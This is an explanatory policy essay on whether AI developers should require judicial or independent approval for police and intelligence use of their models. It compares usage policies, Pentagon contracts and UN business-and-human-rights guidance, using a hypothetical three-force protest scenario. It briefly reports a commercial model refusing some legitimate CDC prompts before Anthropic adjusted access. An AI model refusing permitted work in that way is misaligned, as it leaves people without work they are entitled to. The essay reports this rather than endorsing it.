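# Should AI developers refuse or restrict government and police use that lacks independent authorisation?

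## What independent authorisation is, and where a developer could require it

Police forces, intelligence agencies and armed forces buy artificial intelligence from private companies. Mostly they buy access to a model, which is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and images and can read documents, describe pictures, answer questions and operate other software. The company that builds the model is its developer. *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, a May 2026 survey of such deals by the campaign group Privacy International, describes the US and increasingly the UK as "customers and business partners" of the AI industry. Its examples include the $200 million contracts that the Pentagon offered to companies such as Anthropic, Google and xAI.

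Government agencies use AI models for some work that intrudes on people's private lives. In many countries, an agency that wants to tap a phone or search a home must first get independent authorisation, which means persuading a judge or someone else outside the agency that it has good reason. In others, the agency's own chief can approve the intrusion, or no approval is needed. A developer that sells to these agencies can defer to each country's law or make independent authorisation a condition of access.

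Independent authorisation means approval of a specific use of power by a body outside the agency that wants to use it. A parliament that passes a law on phone searches has not approved any particular search, and neither has the official who signed the contract for the software. Approval from within the agency, or from the minister who directs it, is self-authorisation, however senior the person who signs.

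Governments also ask AI companies for records about the companies' own users. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion of such demands at the Global Network Initiative, a forum of companies, academics and civil-society groups. Developers may keep users' prompts, whole conversations and inferences about users, and police can ask for all of it. Police can also ask who typed a given prompt. In one US case, the government sought to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts the user had shared with an undercover FBI officer. In these disputes, the developer holds the information and the state uses legal process to get it. The subject here is the agency as customer, which already has the information or collects it by other means, and wants a tool to process it. The developer may never see the agency's warrant, if it has one.

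### What agencies do with the models

According to Computer Weekly's *AI tools offer 'near-real-time' analysis of data from seized mobile phones*, investigators used to send a seized phone to a laboratory, where an expert selected data on the basis of the search warrant and sent it back. The Israeli company Cellebrite now sells software that lets investigators query the phone's contents themselves as soon as the data is uploaded. The software maps where the phone has been, finds links between several devices, and flags oddities, such as two regular contacts who suddenly stop calling each other. It can also identify the phone's owner by searching public sources for the email addresses linked to its apps.

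Cellebrite claims that in one Australian counter-terrorism case its software found evidence of a planned attack in three minutes, against two to three weeks for a human analyst. In a testimonial written for the company, a Texas sheriff's office says the software summarised a phone holding 200,000 text messages in a fraction of the usual time. Peter Sommer, a forensic expert, told Computer Weekly that anyone who wants the results to stand up in court must check them by hand against the original data, which reduces the time saved. An agency that only wants to know who went to a demonstration can skip that check because it doesn't need evidence for court.

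Police want such tools partly because evidence takes so long to review. According to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, an average fraud case in the UK contains over four million documents, and the ministry wants police to use AI to review and summarise evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Smartphones Now Involved in Nearly Every Police Investigation* reports a vendor's survey of investigators, in which 68% named the time it takes to review digital evidence as their biggest challenge. A third said their agency's policies forbid using AI to review it.

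Matching faces is a separate task with its own software. It is formally called remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance and without their participation by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. London's police are expanding their use of live facial recognition, according to AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Intelligence agencies and armed forces use general-purpose models more for reading and drafting. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic said US national security agencies use its model, Claude, for work that includes intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

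Agencies did nearly all of this before, using people to watch the footage, read the messages and chart who knew whom. No statute had to limit the scale of this work, because a force had enough staff to do it for a few dozen suspects but not for ten thousand marchers.

### Three police forces and one protest

Suppose police forces in three countries each want to use the same model after a large protest. Each force has street video, phone data and public social media posts, and wants the model to identify everyone who attended and write a profile of each person covering their name, contacts, movements and opinions. Each acts within its own country's law. Force A needs a judge's order before it may start, Force B needs its own chief's signature, and Force C needs no authorisation.

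Force C resembles real police forces. Privacy International's *Prosecuted for Protesting* found in January 2025 that police often deploy protest surveillance in secret and without a clear legal basis. In July 2026, Kava and Karunakaran described in *Explained* a public-interest case before the Delhi High Court over police surveillance of a protest at Jantar Mantar, the city's customary protest site. India has no dedicated law on facial recognition, but a court may still rule under general privacy law, so the Delhi police are in a less certain position than Force C.

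Most people in the footage are under no suspicion. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) distinguishes targeted surveillance, which starts from prior suspicion of a person or organisation, from untargeted surveillance, which does not. This distinction is relevant to all three forces. A request to profile everyone at a protest is untargeted, which makes it harder to approve than a warrant for one person's phone, whoever decides.

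### From a judge's warrant to no approval at all

The strongest form of authorisation is a warrant that the agency must get from a judge before it acts. The judge does not work for the agency, hears its reasons, and can refuse. This is also the most common arrangement for targeted surveillance by intelligence services in the European Union. By FRA's count in 2023, judicial authorities authorise it in 19 of the 27 member states.

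Authorisation can also come from an independent commissioner or administrative body. In the Netherlands, a minister authorises surveillance, and a separate commission then assesses whether the authorisation is lawful and blocks the surveillance if it is not. *Authorisations*, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), describes the UK's "double lock". A minister or chief officer first decides that a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and for the most intrusive powers a judicial commissioner must approve that decision before the warrant can be issued. FRA's *Surveillance by intelligence services* separates bodies that issue warrants themselves from bodies that review warrants someone else has signed. The difference can matter because a British commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions, and may defer to them more than a judge would defer to a request that comes straight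 from the agency.

The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that a commissioner can be independent enough. According to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, the court in *Klass v. Germany* called a judge desirable but not mandatory, and was satisfied with supervision by an official qualified for judicial office together with an independent parliamentary board. The Venice Commission's *Report on a rule of law and human rights compliant regulation* describes a Bosnian case that shows the limit. The disputed law required the consent of the chairman of the Council of Ministers, who heads the government and is therefore part of the executive. Bosnia's Constitutional Court said that a non-judicial body may exercise control provided it is sufficiently independent of the executive.

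That case marks the step down to self-authorisation, where a minister or a senior officer approves the use. Force B is in this category. Self-authorisation has serious defenders, including the UK parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. In March 2015 it concluded that ministers should go on signing interception warrants because, as Just Security quotes it, they are "able to take into account the wider context". A minister can weigh a diplomatic risk that a judge may never hear about. A minister also answers for the agency's successes and failures, and so has a stake in the decision.

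Review that comes only afterwards is weaker still. Britain allows it as an exception in emergencies, such as an immediate threat to life, when the agency may act first and a commissioner then approves or quashes the warrant. The ranking is arguable, since an outsider who can quash a warrant is more independent than a chief who signs in advance. But later review would help little in the protest example, because once a force has identified ten thousand people, its officers still know the names even if the warrant is quashed. Force C ranks lowest because it has no approval before or after.

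Only a judge's warrant or an independent body's approval, given in advance, counts as independent authorisation. The kind of approval required can vary within a country. FRA lists several member states in which two or more bodies authorise surveillance, depending on the measure, and IPCO notes that some British authorities may approve certain activities internally. A developer that wanted to require outside approval would therefore have to look at the particular use rather than rely on a list of approved countries.

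It would also have to specify exactly what the outsider must have approved. Force A's judge might sign an order to collect phone data without ever learning that a model will turn the data into profiles. Techdirt's *Cellebrite Dumps AI Into Its Cell Phone-Scraping Tool*, a hostile commentary from a technology blog, says there is "almost zero chance" that US magistrates know, when police ask for a warrant to search a phone, that AI will do the searching. This is a guess, and the blog offers no count. But a warrant for the data is different from a warrant for the analysis, and the older practice of having an expert pick out data under the warrant hid the difference.

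### How a model reaches an agency

What a developer can require depends partly on what it can see, and that varies a great deal with the route of supply.

A developer keeps the most control when an agency sends requests to the developer's own service over the internet, as any business customer would. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government, describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training that shapes how the model behaves, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to allow suitable uses.

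Many agencies buy through a cloud reseller instead. Amazon Web Services, for example, offers several developers' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that Amazon runs the models in accounts the developers cannot enter, and does not pass on customers' prompts or the models' answers. Under those terms, a developer would not see Force B's request. But the terms can change. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers could use them on Bedrock only if they agreed to share their prompts and the models' answers with Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and might have people review them. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* attacked this as a betrayal of customers who had chosen Bedrock to keep their data from developers. That criticism may be right. The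 episode also shows that a developer with a model people want can set conditions through a reseller, and that withholding customers' data from developers is a commercial choice.

A developer is further removed from the agency when it supplies an integrator, a company that builds the developer's model into its own product and sells that product to the agency. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *New Zealand*, an inventory of AI tools in that country's law enforcement and defence, lists Azure OpenAI Information Assistant and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat alongside specialist products such as Cellebrite, BriefCam and Clearview AI. General-purpose models thus reach agencies under another company's name. The developer's contract is with the integrator, and its conditions bind the police only if the integrator writes them into its own contract with the police. US defence contractors sell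 products containing Claude in this way. An Anthropic executive commented on the use of Claude in a military operation to a software vendor that supported the operation, and the department treated the comment as a grievance.

A developer may see nothing of how its model is used on a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet. Anthropic supplies Claude Gov models for national security work. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts and cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is deployed. A monitoring tool records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The usage policy is "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic also cannot secretly change a model through an update, because it has to train a whole new model to replace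 the old one, and the department and outside cloud companies test each new model before use. Anthropic's remaining leverage is its choice of whether to supply the next version.

A developer can stay involved in a deployment even when it is secret. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment in which the model stays in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates its own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances take part. The company says this lets it "independently verify" that the department respects OpenAI's limits. This is OpenAI's account of its own contract, but the design clearly gives it a larger role than simply handing over the model would.

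A developer cannot withhold access to an open-weight model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can attach a licence that forbids profiling protesters, and might sue someone who broke it, but only if it found out. All three forces could run such a model without the developer knowing.

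### Four ways to restrict a sale

The baseline is a contract for "any lawful use" or "all lawful uses", which lets the government customer use the model for anything the law allows, with no added limits from the developer. The Department of War told Anthropic in autumn 2025 that it must accept this wording. A developer that wants narrower terms has four main options, which it can combine.

An authorisation condition is a term of sale that allows a use only if an independent body has approved it. The developer checks that somebody outside the agency has judged the use justified, and does not make that judgement itself. This differs from a company veto, where the developer decides, though the two are easy to confuse in a negotiation. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War who handled the talks with Anthropic, said the company's leadership had told the department it would have to call the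 company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies. If such a call had been required, the approving body would have been the vendor, which has no public mandate to give that approval.

A fixed prohibition bars a kind of use no matter who has approved it. Anthropic's two limits in that dispute, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, were fixed prohibitions, so a judge's approval would not have lifted them.

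In customer screening, which banks and others call know-your-customer, the developer checks who the customer is, who controls it and what it wants the product for. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Screening can keep out a police force with a bad record, but it does not by itself restrict how an approved force uses the product.

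Refusing to sell is the bluntest option because it stops the police force from using the model for the protest search or for sorting four million documents in a fraud case.

Applied to the protest, and on the assumption that each force keeps to its contract, the options come out like this:

| Developer's terms | Force A | Force B | Force C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Yes, with the judge's order | Yes, with the chief's signature | Yes |
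| Authorisation condition | Yes, with the judge's order | No | No |
| Fixed prohibition on profiling protesters | No | No | No |
| Customer screening | Only if the force passes | Only if the force passes | Only if the force passes |
| Refusal to sell to police | No | No | No |

Of these, only the authorisation condition depends on how the three forces differ. The answer for Forces B and C is "No", although either could in principle meet the condition by finding an independent body to approve the search. But their courts may have no procedure for hearing such a request, because no law ever required one. In that case, the condition would amount to a ban on this use for every police force in the country.

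## What developers' terms now say about government and police customers

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires customers to get a judge's approval before using its models. Their general rules for customers, called an acceptable use policy or usage policy, don't mention warrants. Both companies still restrict police work heavily. They ban some uses outright and decide for themselves whether to allow others.

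Both rewrote their rules in autumn 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, gives 12 November as the date on which the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. On the uses that matter most to police forces and armies, they compare like this:

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Bars tracking people without their consent through their location, communications, online activity or associations | Bars monitoring or profiling people through their private information without their authorisation |
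| Biometric identification | Bars facial recognition used to track people without their consent | Bars real-time remote identification in public spaces, and facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them |
| Predictive policing | Bars it, along with suggesting whom to investigate, charge or arrest | Bars predicting that someone will offend solely from personal traits or profiling |
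| Military use | Bars weapons design, targeting and battlefield management | Bars developing, buying or using weapons |
| Special terms for governments | Tailored contracts, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate | Case-by-case exceptions, after OpenAI's own review |

### Whose permission counts

Anthropic's main exception is for consent. For example, a bank may use Claude to screen accounts for fraud if its customers have agreed. Warrants exist to let police proceed without a suspect's consent, but Anthropic's policy has no exception for a search that a court has approved. It also bars tools that intercept communications or monitor devices "without authorization of the system owner", and the owner of a tapped phone is usually the person the police want to hear. The policy mentions courts only as users, permitting "legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies or courts".

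Anthropic's surveillance ban extends to "analysis of previously collected data", so it seems to cover searching a seized phone for its owner's movements and contacts, as Cellebrite's software does, even when a judge has signed a warrant for the phone. It is less clear whether the terms allow document review in a fraud case. Summarising invoices does not track anyone, but Anthropic also bars suggesting decisions to investigate or charge, and a summary written for a prosecutor can come close to that. Another clause bars any law enforcement application that "violates or impairs the liberty" of a person. Read literally, that would cover any use that helps to imprison a guilty person, which Anthropic is very unlikely to have intended.

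These rules apply to people who reach Claude through a cloud reseller or inside another company's product. Anthropic's terms for US agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft repeat the obligation. An agency that wants to do more than the rules allow has to negotiate with Anthropic, which says it may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Legal authorities are the powers the law gives an agency, so Anthropic could take account of a warrant requirement when it writes such a contract, but the policy doesn't oblige it to.

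OpenAI requires approval more openly. It bars use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", so a police force needs an outsider's permission to use OpenAI's models for police work, but that outsider is the vendor. OpenAI reviews the customer, the proposed use, the safeguards and the customer's promises to comply, and can then lift certain restrictions for that customer and use. Unlike a judge, who approves a particular search for stated reasons, OpenAI approves a type of work in advance.

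### How close OpenAI comes to an authorisation condition

OpenAI comes closest to requiring independent authorisation. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, published in July 2026 and since written into its usage policy, it says it will not support using AI to circumvent "oversight and audit requirements, approval requirements, or lines of responsibility". If the law requires a judge to approve a search, a police force that skipped the judge would also break OpenAI's terms, giving OpenAI a reason to cut it off. But the principle adds no approval requirement of its own, so where the law requires only the police chief's signature, OpenAI's terms require nothing more.

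Other passages in the principles go further. OpenAI says it should not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use", and that some countries' legal frameworks may need to change before deployment is appropriate. When it chooses partners, it will weigh "meaningful oversight" and the strength of the laws that hold an agency to account. OpenAI could rely on any of these to turn down a force that answers to nobody. Still, the principles fall short of requiring independent authorisation, because the "government oversight officials" they call for may belong to the same executive as the agency and may review a use only after it has happened.

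The principles also rule out mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI describes partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". They do not specify who must give authorisation. In a statement included in an Amnesty International document, OpenAI (2026) lists mass domestic surveillance among the illegal activities it prohibits, alongside torture and war crimes. It is therefore unclear whether the ban covers mass surveillance that a country's own law allows. OpenAI expects to settle such questions case by case and build up what it calls "case law". It promises to share these precedents within the company but does not promise to publish them.

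OpenAI also prohibits automated findings that someone "meets the legal standard" for being watched, arrested, detained or refused essential services. A police force therefore may not let the model decide that there are grounds to watch someone. It could presumably have the model draft a warrant application, provided the officer who takes it to the judge exercises real judgement over it.

### Anthropic's terms for the Department of War

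The US Department of War, or Pentagon, negotiates its own terms. In 2024 Anthropic began making exceptions for selected US agencies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, these exceptions allowed "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", for example to combat human trafficking or give early warning of military activity. An agency can have legal authority without a judge's involvement, so this policy too requires a judge's approval only where the law does. Anthropic kept its bans on designing or using weapons, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations.

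By January 2026 the permitted work had grown. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy for the department's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as well as analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's two fixed prohibitions, on "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", had applied throughout. That wording, from a filing in the case, does not specify how many people must be watched for surveillance to be "mass", though a wiretap on one American suspect presumably does not count. It also does not cover surveillance of foreigners on any scale.

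Anthropic defended the first of these limits partly by arguing that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. The department wanted no such limits. The blogger thezvi says in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's original contract had no "all lawful use" clause and that such explicit wording is unusual in defence contracts. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. According to Lawfare, they had 180 days to do so. Anthropic refused to drop its two prohibitions, and its competitors signed.

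### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026 and published extracts the next day. The first extract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". Most of what follows restates rules that already bound the department.

For example, the clause on autonomous weapons says OpenAI's model may not independently direct them "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, the clause forbids nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post written in consultation with an expert in national security law, argues that the existing rules are limited. Its authors know of no act of Congress that deals specifically with autonomous weapons. They consider the department's own Directive 3000.09 vague, and the department can rewrite it. The contract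 also cites that directive's testing requirements, but this adds no new requirements.

The clause on intelligence work requires the department to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and several other authorities. This involves warrants indirectly, because the Fourth Amendment of the US Constitution sets the conditions for search warrants and the 1978 act created a court that approves some intelligence surveillance. But the department already had to obey both. A ban on "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information ends with the words "as consistent with these authorities", so it may forbid only what those laws forbid. The clause on domestic policing likewise refers to an existing law, the nineteenth-century Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army as a police force.

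The amendment of 2 March adds that the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans at home, and it records the department's understanding that this covers personal data bought from commercial sellers. US agencies can often buy information that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand, so on this point the contract appears to go beyond the law. The ban also isn't limited to mass surveillance, so on its face it would protect even a single American, which Anthropic's wording does not. But the sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which lets the department's lawyers argue that lawful surveillance is still allowed. Because of the word "intentionally", the ban also doesn't cover anything the model picks up by accident.

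OpenAI also reports that the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This is a real limit, but the two parties can lift it whenever they agree to.

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later, looser rule would not loosen the contract. Astral Codex Ten replies that contract law doesn't usually work that way. The published extracts give OpenAI only limited support. They cite Directive 3000.09 by the date of its current version, 25 January 2023, but the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. A change of policy would be most likely to affect that clause.

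OpenAI's stronger limits are technical. It keeps the model in the cloud, which no law requires, and argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model running on the device itself. It also retains "full discretion" over its safety software, which the department could otherwise have asked it to switch off.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing under freedom of information law. OpenAI's February amendment and the classified-network contract each contain a section headed "System Oversight", and the government blacked out both sections. Another of the released papers describes models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording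 and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the paper as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI may well be right, but outsiders cannot compare the draft with the signed contract.

### Google, xAI and Microsoft

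Google's April 2026 deal allows its system to be used on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web quotes a clause saying the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". If Google wanted a prohibition, this wording is weak. "Should not" is softer than "shall not", and the oversight condition can be read as applying to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, the department may monitor the whole population as long as a suitable person supervises, and that person could be the officer who ordered the surveillance.

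Other terms weaken the clause further. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* adds that Google must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it controls its own. Google says it shares the industry's position against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) say such commitments rest on language that is not legally binding, and the wording of Google's clause, at least, supports that criticism.

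xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears to have asked for less. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), it accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic had refused. The papers that Biddle describes include no oversight section for xAI or for Google, though the government had yet to release those companies' classified-network contracts.

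Microsoft was among seven companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May 2026, DW reported. Built In says the language of Microsoft's deal resembles Google's. Microsoft has separate rules on police use of facial recognition.

### How the policies got here

The companies' early rules were blunter. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred "any law enforcement application", but let only US police use Claude for back-office work and some data analysis, such as locating missing persons. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" use until January 2024, when it removed the ban in an update that its changelog describes as making the policies "clearer". Several OpenAI employees have said that while the ban was in force, the Pentagon was already using the company's models through Microsoft's Azure service, which TechRadar reports was not subject to the same policies. Meta at first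 prohibited military work with its Llama models but had dropped that rule by November 2024, according to Fortune (2024). In 2025 Google revised its AI principles and, Biddle writes, dropped a pledge not to use AI for surveillance or for technology whose main purpose is to injure people.

Not every change has loosened the rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) required human review before anyone automated a high-stakes "decision" in law enforcement or national security. The 2026 version requires it for high-stakes "actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights or safety. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon before it published its national security principles, but *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the principles apply to that existing work. Anthropic's current policy no longer treats US police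 differently from others. It also has no exception for missing persons, so a police force that wanted to trace one through phone data would probably need a tailored contract.

### What the three police forces could do

Forces A, B and C want to identify and profile everyone at a protest using facial recognition, phone data tracking and files on people's associations, all without consent. Anthropic's general policy prohibits this for all three, even though Force A has a court order. Each force could ask for a tailored contract, and Anthropic would then decide for itself how much weight to give Force A's order.

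Each force would first need OpenAI's approval. Force A has the best case, because a judge has authorised the search and can act as a check on it, but OpenAI might still refuse. Profiling thousands of people who are under no suspicion looks "unconstrained" even with a judge's order, and OpenAI's principles also exclude retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights. Force B's chief has given the only approval that local law demands, so Force B is not evading an approval requirement, and Force C has none to evade. To refuse Force C because it lacks approval, OpenAI would have to rely on its broader statements about missing oversight, and it has left itself a lot of discretion over how to apply them.

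Police forces do not buy on the Pentagon's terms, but governments could ask for the same wording. xAI's "all lawful use" would permit all three forces' searches. Google's terms probably would too, since each force could appoint an officer to supervise the search. The prohibitions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's Pentagon terms protect Americans, and the three forces are in different countries, so those prohibitions could stop at most one of them. Even xAI's wording, the loosest, would not permit Force A's search without the judge's order, because the search would then be unlawful.

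## The case for requiring independent approval

Under the terms described so far, no developer insists on outside approval where the law doesn't. The argument that one should runs as follows:

1. The cost of labour used to limit how many people an agency could watch, and AI removes most of that limit.
2. An agency that approves its own requests has no outside check to replace it.
3. A developer that sells to such an agency knows roughly what it is supplying, and can attach conditions to the sale.
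4. A condition that defers to a judge or commissioner in the customer's own country imposes less of the developer's judgement than a fixed prohibition does.
5. So the developer should require that approval for intrusive uses, even where local law does not.

The claim about labour has the best support. The Internet Governance Project (2026) points out that before AI, analysing purchased data at scale was slow and difficult. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* (2026) likewise describes governments' limited capacity to process data as one of the past constraints on surveillance. If an officer needs a day to compile a profile of one marcher, ten thousand profiles would keep about 45 officers busy for a year. With a capable model, the task would need so little labour that only law or conscience would hold a police chief back.

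Privacy International wants governments to regulate the companies that trade in personal data, and the Internet Governance Project wants laws that protect developers who keep to their safety standards. Neither concludes that developers should demand warrants.

Police surveillance of a protest can do harm even if nobody is arrested. Gina Romero, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, reported to the Human Rights Council in June 2026 on how digital surveillance deters people from organising. In Tech Policy Press' *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance*, she cites a study covering 84 countries and territories and describes activists who gave up human rights work under the strain. Ghosh (2026) reports in *On the State's Radar* that the study drew on consultations with activists, journalists and public defenders. Such testimony is good evidence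 that surveillance deters people, but it can't show how many.

The argument against self-approval rests on incentives, since the chief who signs a request also wants the results. Some chiefs are still scrupulous. Some judges sign whatever they receive, and the argument fails in a country where most of them do.

A developer that bans profiling protesters has decided that no protest anywhere could justify it. If the developer requires independent authorisation instead, the decision goes to someone who knows the local law and has seen the police's reasons. But the developer still chooses which uses need approval and which bodies count as independent, and for Forces B and C those choices determine whether the use is allowed. Their governments could reasonably call the developer's role interference.

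### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a supplier

The developer's knowledge and leverage matter because of the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2011. The Principles are not a treaty, but they apply to companies of every size and sector, and they treat a state agency as a business relationship like any other. A company's responsibility depends on how it is involved in the harm. The examples here are hypothetical:

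| Involvement | Example with an AI model | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | The developer compiles files on protesters from its own users' conversations | Stop, and help to remedy the harm |
| It contributes to the harm | The developer adapts a model to profile protesters for a force that it knows jails them | Stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm, and help to remedy it |
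| Its product is linked to the harm | A force buys ordinary access through a reseller and profiles protesters in breach of the terms | Use its leverage, try to gain more, and consider leaving if that fails |

Most sales to police would fall between the last two rows. B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use*, a paper from the UN human rights office's technology project, states that a company can cause or contribute to harm that a third party inflicts using its product. So a developer can't assume that it is merely linked to the harm because a police officer typed the prompt. Criminal complicity is much harder to establish. In most international case law it means knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on a crime, and selling a document-search tool to an ordinary police force falls far short of that standard.

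In the Principles, leverage means the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the harm. The commentary notes that a company can already reduce risks when it structures a contract, and an authorisation condition would be part of that contract. A company with too little leverage should seek more, for instance by offering the customer incentives or working with others. For AI developers, working with others might mean adopting the same clause as their competitors. Otherwise, the Internet Governance Project warns, a rival willing to accommodate the government can immediately undercut a company that sets limits. If the company still lacks leverage, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that doing so could cause. Ruggie (2016), who led the drafting of the Principles, wrote that leaving must be an option, particularly where abuses are severe and nothing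 improves within a reasonable time.

None of this amounts to a requirement for independent authorisation. The Principles deal with harm to human rights, and an agency can violate someone's rights with a judge's approval or respect them without it. Rights and authorisation are more closely linked in the view of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. The UN Human Rights Council's *Surveillance and human rights* (2019), a report by David Kaye, then Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, notes that the Committee told Italy in 2017 that the right to privacy requires judges to take part in authorising surveillance, interception and hacking in all cases. If the Committee is right, Force B's chief violates that right by acting alone, and a developer that supplies the tool bears some responsibility. Applying the same rule to AI analysis of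 data that a force already holds would need further argument.

### The closest precedents

Kaye came closest to proposing the full condition. He was writing about commercial spyware such as Pegasus, which governments had reportedly used against journalists and activists. He asked companies to stop selling and supporting such tools immediately, until they could show adequate due diligence, transparency and accountability. He also asked governments to stop licensing exports until there was convincing evidence that sellers either could technically restrict the tools to lawful purposes or would export them only to countries where an "independent and impartial judicial body" authorises their use.

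That last test closely resembles an authorisation condition, but Kaye addressed it to the governments that license exports. It also applies to countries, whereas an authorisation condition applies to each search. And he was mostly concerned with tools built for spying, which are easier to single out than a model that can read both invoices and seized phones. Kaye also called judicial authorisation "necessary but insufficient" and asked for public control over the purchase of surveillance tools, as in Oakland, California, where an ordinance provides for public notice, consultation and regular reports.

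The US Department of State's *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles* (2020) presents voluntary guidance for US companies on sales to foreign governments. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), the guidance covers products that can collect or exploit sensitive data about people, even if their makers never intended it. General-purpose AI models appear to qualify. The department's list of red flags includes a lack of "independent judicial or other appropriate oversight". A seller that finds this red flag should weigh it against everything else it knows, and may still go ahead with the sale.

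The department's advice on contracts is more specific. It says sellers should limit how customers may use the product and reserve the right, at their sole discretion, to cut off access if they find evidence of misuse. Where possible, they should provide access through the cloud, which they can withdraw, rather than install the product on the customer's machines. They should also review the customer again before renewing a licence and after political changes that could lead to misuse. A developer could put most of this into an authorisation condition. But it couldn't cite the guidance to justify conditions on the FBI, because the guidance covers only foreign customers.

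ITIF (2019), a technology think tank in Washington, complained in response to the draft that many companies cannot judge whether a foreign agency is likely to misuse a product. That seems right, and it slightly supports requiring authorisation, because asking whether a judge approved a search is simpler than predicting how a police force will behave, although checking the answer may not be.

The nearest proposal for AI contracts comes from Lawfare's editor in chief. In *The Situation*, Wittes (2026) supported Anthropic's lawsuit but thought its ban on "mass surveillance" too vague. He suggested that the ban cover covert intelligence-gathering meant to collect bulk data on large numbers of Americans "in the absence of a warrant or some other legal process". A warrant would therefore lift the restriction, which it would not do under Anthropic's terms. "Some other legal process" is looser than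 independent authorisation, because US agencies can issue some subpoenas without asking a judge. Wittes also considered allowing only surveillance of communications that Congress has authorised by statute, but rejected this because it would miss satellite images, purchase records and DNA databases.

Wittes would restrict the acquisition of data but not its analysis. He thinks Anthropic should not regulate how the government handles data it lawfully holds, and he worries about blocking studies of disease. His rule would leave all three forces free to profile the marchers, because they already have the footage and the phone data. It also fits badly with the argument about labour, since analysis is the part that AI has made easier. A clause can exempt disease statistics by covering only analysis that singles people out.

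Other researchers worry that a small group could use AI to seize control of a state, because it would no longer need the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask developers to add rules against assisting coups to their models' specifications and to their terms of service for government contracts. One of these rules is that AI systems follow the law. That rule would not stop Force C, which breaks no law.

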